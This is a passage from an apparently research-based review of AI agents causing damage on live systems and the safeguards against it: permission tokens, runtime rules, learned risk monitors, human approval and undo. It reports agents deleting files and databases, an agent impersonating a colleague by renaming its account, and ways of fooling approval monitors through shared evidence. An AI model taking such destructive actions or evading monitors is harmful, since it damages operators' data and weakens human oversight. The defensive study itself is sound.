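| Hidden corruption | 23 | 29 |
| Financial harm | 19 | 10 |
| Total | 137 | 138 |

Deletion is the most common kind of reported damage in both columns. Halamish and Tokarev acknowledge that their collection favours dramatic public cases, so deletion may not be the most common kind of damage overall.

The paper found 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp rise from December, which it attributes to agents getting more freedom to act unattended. That is plausible, but by then more companies were using agents and more journalists were writing about them, so reports could have risen even if each agent had become safer.

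Calculating a deletion rate requires the total number of tasks, including those that went well. If agents had carried out a million tasks on live systems in this period, 65 deletions would be about one in 15,000 tasks, and if they had carried out a billion, about one in 15 million. Unreported deletions would raise either rate by an unknown amount.

Public trackers don't solve this. The AI Incident Database generally lists an incident only after someone outside the database has reported it. An AI system wrote the OECD tracker's entry on PocketOS, a car-rental software company, and the entry files the company under real estate. Cyera drew on both trackers, so neither is an independent check on its count.

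Surveys avoid some of the selection by asking organisations directly. Claw Times reports that in a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, 65% of organisations had experienced at least one cybersecurity incident caused by AI agents in the past year. The association worked with Token Security, which sells security products, so this figure isn't independent either. The figure covers leaks and disruption as well as deletion, and an organisation that ran one agent counts the same as one that ran thousands.

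The reports also don't compare agents with people doing the same work. In April 2022, with no AI agent involved, the software company Atlassian ran a script meant to delete an old app from its customers' sites. Somebody had given the script the sites' ID numbers instead of the app's, and it didn't check which kind it had received. In 23 minutes it deleted 883 sites belonging to 775 customers.

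## Which protections for agents on live systems work, and what do they assume?

Most protections for agents adapt methods that operators have long used to protect live systems from faulty scripts and administrators' mistakes. Operators can restrict what an agent can reach, check its commands, require it to ask a person, or undo what it did. Each method resembles something in the theory of safe learning, which shows what the method must assume to give a guarantee.

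| Protection | Formal counterpart | What the proof requires |
|---|---|---|
| Limited permissions and test systems | Safe set | No sequence of permitted actions leads to danger |
| Written runtime rules | Shield | A model of every dangerous thing the environment can do |
| Learned predictors of risk | Safety critic | Accurate estimates in every situation the agent meets |
| Approval by a person | Mentor | A mentor who is almost always safe, and a rule that asks in every unfamiliar case |
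| Undo | Return policy | A way back that works from the state the action leads to |

### Permissions and test systems

The surest way to stop an agent from erasing a database is to give it no means of doing so. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to the harness, the software that turns a language model's requests into actions. A person writes a grant that lists what the agent may use, such as one folder and three websites. L3M then creates a digital token for each item, and no operation on files, programs or the network runs without a matching token. An agent without a network token isn't offered the network tools. Eisenach and colleagues assume that a malicious web page has taken over the model completely, and even then the model can do only what its grant allows.

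L3M's file tools also do not follow symbolic links, which closely resemble the Windows junctions through which Claude Code deleted 48,218 files. A similar check would probably have confined that deletion to the test copy.

Permissions can leak when one agent hands work to another. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes that an agent should use only those of its permissions that everyone before it in the chain also has. If a planning agent may read logs and restart servers, and passes a job to an agent that may read logs and delete files, the second agent can only read logs while it does that job. The rule held in every trial of the decision-making software, which took a few microseconds per decision. Tallam argues for the architecture's safety properties but does not formally prove them, and leaves a full test with live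 agents to later work.

A permission can be no narrower than the service enforcing it allows, as the PocketOS token showed. L3M can control which cloud credentials a session receives, but the cloud provider decides what those credentials allow.

Even a well-enforced list of permissions isn't a safe set, because it restricts actions regardless of the state they lead to. Suppose the maintenance agent may write log files to a single folder. Each file is harmless by itself, but the ten-thousandth fills the disk and stops the database. Tallam recommends keeping track of a whole session for a similar reason, because an agent that may read confidential records and send messages can leak the records by doing both. To turn a list of permissions into a safe set, someone would have to prove that no sequence of permitted actions causes harm. Eisenach and colleagues have proved many of L3M's individual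 checks in the proof language Lean, but they say they have no such theorem for a whole session.

Operators can also let an agent make its mistakes on a separate test system, but success there may not carry over to the live one. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested a team of language-model agents that repairs cloud services. The team solved 9 of 18 repair problems in ITBench, a set of emulated cloud failures. In eight ITBench problems, the agents restarted the failing components one by one. This worked because the test software couldn't recognise a restarted component and so didn't put the fault back. Chen and colleagues point out that a wrong setting or a broken disk would survive a restart.

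Trial and error is safer still when none of the learner's available actions is harmful. In *SENTINEL-RL*, Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a policy that investigates possible break-ins, and tested it on events recorded over 58 days on a real network. The policy has five actions. Four look up information, such as firewall records, and the fifth ends the investigation with a verdict, which the software blocks until at least two sources support it. Only a person can approve isolating a computer or disabling an account. The policy's exploration therefore can't take a server offline, which brings the design close to a true safe set. But the policy found only 87% of the labelled attacks, and limiting its actions doesn't prevent harm from the attacks it missed.

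### Written rules

Permissions are often too coarse. The maintenance agent may need to delete old files but not customers' files, and a rule checked while the agent works can distinguish them. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing such rules. Each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. On the server, a rule might trigger before any command, check whether the command deletes something outside the temporary folder, and if so, pause for a person's decision. A rule can also stop the task, run a different action, or prompt the language model to reconsider.

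In tests with an agent that writes and runs code, AgentSpec stopped more than 90% of unsafe programs. It also stopped a household-robot agent from completing any hazardous task in ten categories. Without AgentSpec's rules, the robot agent had completed up to 79% of the hazardous tasks in a category. With the rules, its success on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%, and the checks took milliseconds.

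But whoever wrote the rules already knew about these dangers, because they worked from detailed descriptions of the risks. The tests also show little about commands like D. In one category, the code agent was asked to delete sensitive files, but it refused all 30 requests, so AgentSpec had nothing to stop.

Rules can also miss a known danger when it takes a new form. One of AgentSpec's example checks looks for destructive commands such as rm, the standard Unix command for deleting files. A check limited to commands like rm would have missed both the web request that deleted PocketOS's volume and the "migrate diff" command that wiped a live database.

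AgentSpec acts at the same point as a post-posed shield, between the agent's choice and its execution. But its rules check only the proposed action and what has happened so far, not everything that could happen next. If D destroys only the decryption key, a rule will block D only if the rule's author already knew what happens to the data at the next restart. The proof still lacks a model of the environment, and testing rules against known risks doesn't provide one.

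### Learned predictors of risk

Developers can have a model judge what is risky, rather than write every rule by hand themselves. In a further test, Wang, Poskitt and Sun had OpenAI's o1, a model now two years old, write the rules based on examples from a tenth of their code scenarios. These rules caught 87% of risky programs in the remaining scenarios. o1 also wrote rules for self-driving cars, without any example scenarios, and these prevented violations in 5 of 8 cases.

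A predictor that sounds accurate can still produce mostly false alarms when danger is rare. Suppose one command in 10,000 is dangerous, and a predictor flags 99% of dangerous commands and 1% of safe ones. Out of a million commands, it flags 99 of the 100 dangerous ones and 9,999 safe ones, so only about one alarm in 102 is real.

Adding another predictor helps only if it makes different mistakes. Two predictors that each miss 10% of dangerous commands will together miss 1% if their errors are independent, but 6% if the second misses 60% of the commands that the first missed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of AI monitors that approve payments, in which every reliable way to fool the monitors worked through a source of evidence they shared. Requiring several independent sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best rule that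 counted the monitors' votes was equally safe but blocked 7.4%.

A study by Wang, Wen and colleagues suggests that better use of evidence could prevent many failures. They had the AI model Claude read the full records of 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. By Claude's assessment, an independent judge that read the neglected evidence would have caught 74% of the failures. Nobody has rerun the tasks with such a judge, so this figure is an informed guess.

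The safety proof for a learned critic requires exact estimates and complete training data, and a language model that judges commands has neither. Operators can still measure how often the model is wrong about the commands their own agents propose, including how often it accepts dangerous ones.

### Approval by a person

A person has to respond to the alarms, and many companies already depend on people for this. According to Wang, Wen and colleagues, a study of 86 deployed agent systems found that 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and that 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the results.

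How well people check an agent's work is less clear. In a 2026 experiment that Wang, Wen and colleagues cite, 36 participants supervised a coding agent. They were confident in their supervision but missed defects that produced no visible error, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of specific faults. None of these studies measured how often people approve a command without reading it, which is the figure an operator needs most. If an administrator approves half of all requests unread, about half of the dangerous commands will get through, even if the administrator reviews the rest carefully.

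People often have to approve an agent's actions under conditions that make careful checking difficult. Vallabhaneni and colleagues report a median of 6.3 seconds to detect an alert, investigate it, recommend a response and get a person's approval, which leaves the person a few seconds at most. In AgentSpec's code tests, the researchers examined 333 flagged programs and judged 58 of them, about one in six, to be harmless. Nearly all the flagged programs came from deliberately risky requests. In ordinary work, a much higher share of approval requests would be for harmless actions, and people would get used to clicking "yes".

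To save people's attention, L3M has another model review a doubtful action first. The reviewer rates the action "safe" or "wild" and may suggest an alternative that needs no review. The agent can then switch to the alternative, withdraw the action, or defend it, and a person decides only if the two models still disagree. If nobody is present, the default answer is no. An action also counts as "wild" if the reviewer gives no clear verdict or can't be reached. But if the reviewer wrongly rates an action as safe and the agent keeps it, the action runs without any person seeing it.

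Software can also wrongly register a person's consent. POLAR, the tool by Kang and colleagues that looks for an undo sequence before each call, has an optional mode that searches the user's recent messages for words of consent, so a "yes" to an earlier question could authorise a deletion. Kang and colleagues report no comparative results for this mode.

In Plaut and colleagues' theorem, the mentor chooses the action, but a person answering an approval prompt can only approve or block it. The prompt also appears only when a rule or a model triggers it. The proof depends on a reliable mentor and a guarantee that the agent will ask for help, and approval prompts provide neither.

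### Undo inside the system

Undo works even if nobody recognised the danger beforehand, as long as somebody notices the damage while it can still be reversed. The simplest method is a snapshot, a saved copy of the earlier state. Before an L3M file tool changes a file, the harness saves the old contents in Git. The agent can later rewind to any earlier turn. Eisenach and colleagues proved that rewinding restores the original contents exactly, provided Git returns what it stored. The copies last only until Git's routine clean-up removes them.

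STRATUS combines snapshots with a test of whether the system has become worse. It gives the system a severity score:

μ(s) = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service agreements + w₃ × unhealthy machines.

The weights are positive, and a total outage has infinite severity. Each attempted repair then goes through four steps:

1. The repair agent records the system's current state and severity.
2. It runs a plan of at most 20 commands, while a lock keeps the other agents from changing anything.
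3. It measures the severity again.
4. If the severity is no higher than before, the changes stay. Otherwise an undo agent reverses them, starting with the most recent.

Suppose the severity starts at 15 and a faulty software version raises it to 24 and then 30. The undo agent restores the old version, and the severity returns to 15. The safety proof shows by induction that the severity between repairs never exceeds its starting value, because reading data changes nothing, a successful repair can't raise the severity, and undoing a failed repair returns the system to its previous state.

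Undo also made the agents much more effective. The table compares three versions of STRATUS, all using the language model GPT-4o, on 13 repair problems in an emulated cloud.

| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Undo a failed repair, then try another | 9 |
| Try another repair without undoing the last | 3 |
| One attempt only | 2 |

Without undo, each failed attempt left the system harder to repair. Undo in effect gave the agents the resets that most learning theory assumes. The difference is large, though thirteen problems is a small sample.

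The guarantee covers only the states between repairs, but the repair also affects customers while it is under way, including the minutes when the severity is 30. The limit of 20 commands keeps the repair short but doesn't limit how high the severity can rise.

The severity score can also miss permanent harm. If D destroys the decryption key, no alert sounds and every machine stays healthy, so the score stays the same and STRATUS would keep the change. The same would happen if an agent deleted backups to free disk space, unless an alert monitored the backups.

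STRATUS refuses any action that cannot be undone, or replaces it with one that can. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. This is probably its most important protection, but it depends on the software recognising destructive commands, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may not catch them all. Their proof also assumes perfect undo, which they say remains difficult for data inside applications and for effects on other systems.

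The assumption behind the lock may also fail on a live system. The lock keeps STRATUS's own agents from interfering with one another, but customers and administrators keep making changes, and restoring the whole server would erase those changes. STRATUS avoids much of this problem by restoring only the components that the repair changed.

### Effects that leave the system

Restoring a snapshot can't undo a payment or other effect on an outside service, but software can take a compensating action, such as requesting a refund. Wang, Wen and colleagues describe a system called Planarian that records a compensating action for each remote change and runs these actions when the agent rolls back. This works only if a suitable action exists and succeeds. A seller can refuse a refund, for example.

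Software can also hold an agent's outward effects until they pass a check. Cordon, for example, collects them in an outbox and examines them together before releasing them. If the check fails, the system discards them before they reach anyone outside. For effects that can wait, this is better than undo because there is nothing to reverse. But it doesn't suit an agent that must book a flight and use the confirmation number in its next step, and the check can catch only problems that someone has specified.

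Rolling back can cause new harm. Suppose an agent pays a supplier $500, a later step fails, and the harness restores a snapshot from before the payment. The restored agent has no record of the payment, so it pays again. Researchers demonstrated such double payments in a 2026 study of five agent frameworks, which Wang, Wen and colleagues cite. None of the 95 runs in Wang, Wen and colleagues' own sample had effects on outside systems that a restore would have missed, so we can't estimate from that sample how common the problem is.

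Ordinary software avoids carrying out the same request twice by using an idempotency key, a label that lets the receiving service recognise a request it has already handled. This is harder with language models, because the model rewrites the request from scratch when it retries. "Pay invoice 118" may become "Settle invoice 118 for $500", and a key calculated from the wording would no longer match.

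The same risk arises when a service completes a request but its confirmation gets lost. *UndoBench* (2026) tested agents with and without such faults in 2,880 paired trials. The agents completed 83.5% of tasks when there was no fault but recovered in only 39.0% of trials with one. Retrying duplicated an external effect in 53.3% of trials, and idempotency keys reduced this only to 45.4%. On another benchmark, LIMBO, Wang, Wen and colleagues report that putting a key on every write reduced duplicates from 28% to 4%. This difference suggests that operators should test the services their agents use.

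A more dependable method is to keep a log of irreversible effects outside the snapshot. After a restore, the harness can give the agent the recorded result of the first payment instead of sending a second payment. This requires a complete log, and someone has to identify the irreversible effects beforehand.

### Rating tools by how far they can be undone

L3M classifies every kind of effect by how completely the harness can reverse it.

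| Level | What the harness can restore | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Nothing to restore | Reading a file |
| Reversible | What was there before | Editing a file in the agent's folder |
| Agent-reversible | The agent's own state, though others may have seen the effect | Committing code locally |
| Irreversible | Nothing | Sending code to another server |

L3M classes a tool by its least reversible effect. A tool that edits a settings file and then posts a message to an outside website counts as irreversible, even though the edit is easy to undo. If a developer declares the tool safer than that, L3M won't start.

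However, L3M lets an agent use an irreversible tool without review if tokens limit where all of the tool's effects can reach, on the grounds that a person approved those limits in advance. An agent can send code to an approved server without asking, for instance, although nobody can recall the code afterwards. This rule saves many prompts, but it doesn't limit the harm an action can do at an approved destination. For example, a tool that could delete volumes at one approved hosting company would also skip review. Eisenach and colleagues warn that their ratings show where people should focus their attention, not which actions are harmless.

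POLAR scores individual calls by how recoverable they are, with credit for partial recovery. A hand-written list records whether a call has an exact inverse, an inverse that works only under a stated condition, or a compensating action that loses something. A call that uses something up for good or affects the outside world scores 0. A compensating action scores w(1 − loss), where w is the list author's confidence in the entry. With w = 0.95, a loss of 0.1 gives 0.855, which passes POLAR's threshold of 0.80. A loss of 0.2 gives 0.76, so POLAR blocks the call.

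The condition on an inverse can include facts that aren't clear from the command's name, such as Railway's 48-hour grace period, which covered only deletions made on its website. POLAR would block the API request, but only if whoever wrote the entries knew about this difference and listed website and API deletions separately.

### Three commands and the systems around them

Suppose the maintenance agent proposes three commands at noon. The first would drop the orders table, which has an off-site backup from midnight. The second would delete a volume that holds another database and all its backups. The third would email every customer.

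If the agent drops the table, the company can restore everything except the morning's orders. If it deletes the volume, the company can restore nothing. Sending the email removes nothing from the server, but it can't be undone once customers have read it. Whether each action can be undone depends on arrangements outside the command, such as backups, and changes when they do.

| Command | Can the company reverse it? | What would change the answer |
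|---|---|---|
| Drop the table | Yes, except for orders since midnight | The backup turns out to be unreadable |
| Delete the volume | No | The hosting company keeps another copy elsewhere |
| Send the email | No | The mail server holds outgoing messages for ten minutes |

Reversibility also depends on what the agent has already done. The agent can safely delete the midnight backup of the orders table while the table exists, because it can make a new one, and it can drop the table while the backup exists, because it can restore most of the data. If it does both, whichever comes first, the orders are lost. Rating each command separately would allow both, since either one alone is recoverable. A safe check has to reassess whether the second command can be undone after the first has run.

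A proof of safe return must also start from the state after the action, as Moldovan and Abbeel's return policy and Pflueger and Everett's planner do. The version of POLAR that Kang and colleagues tested checks its conditions against the current state and doesn't simulate the full state after the call. Suppose the list classes a volume deletion as something an agent can reverse if a backup exists. The volume in the example meets that condition when POLAR checks it, but the deletion then removes the backup too.

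L3M is stricter and avoids this mistake by rating any SQL command on a remote database as irreversible and sending it for review, whether the command reads one row or drops a table. The drawback is that people or reviewing models have to check many harmless queries.

### Mistakes that survive a restore

Even a perfect undo may restore the cause of a failure. Wang, Wen and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so the restored agent would have repeated it. In the other four, the mistake had already spread to information shared with other agents. The agents tried to correct the error themselves in 34 runs but never completely removed it.

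The effects of an agent's mistake can remain after the agent's state is restored. In a simulated software company, an agent needed information from a colleague named Alex Turner. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent its question to somebody else and waited 81 turns for a reply. Restoring the agent's memory would have let it try again, but the account would have kept its new name.

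Recovering from errors is harder when agents keep memories between sessions, because a false note may spread to summaries and other agents' records before anyone corrects the original. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviews 435 works on such agents and finds that research concentrates more on storing and retrieving information than on recovering from errors. It calls rollback "the rarest capability". Restoring an old snapshot can also restore a permission that somebody has since withdrawn, so the harness should check permissions again after every restore.

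### Protections that depend on each other

Operators usually combine several protections, and one can depend on another. An administrator may approve dropping a table because a backup exists. If the backup job has been failing for a month, neither the approval nor the backup protects the table. Wang, Wen and colleagues suggest finding such weaknesses by writing down what each protection guarantees and what the next one assumes, then checking that the guarantee covers the assumption. In this example, a person's approval doesn't establish that a backup can restore the table, but a recent test restore would.

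Conditions can also change between a check and the action it permits. Suppose an administrator approves "reset the database" while the settings file points to the test server, but somebody changes the file to point to the live server before the command runs. The approval was sound when given, but the command erases the live database. L3M prevents one version of this problem for Makefiles, which contain build instructions. It ties a person's approval to a fingerprint of the exact contents they read, so any later edit cancels the approval. For the database command, the approval would have to cover the server's address as well as the command's text.
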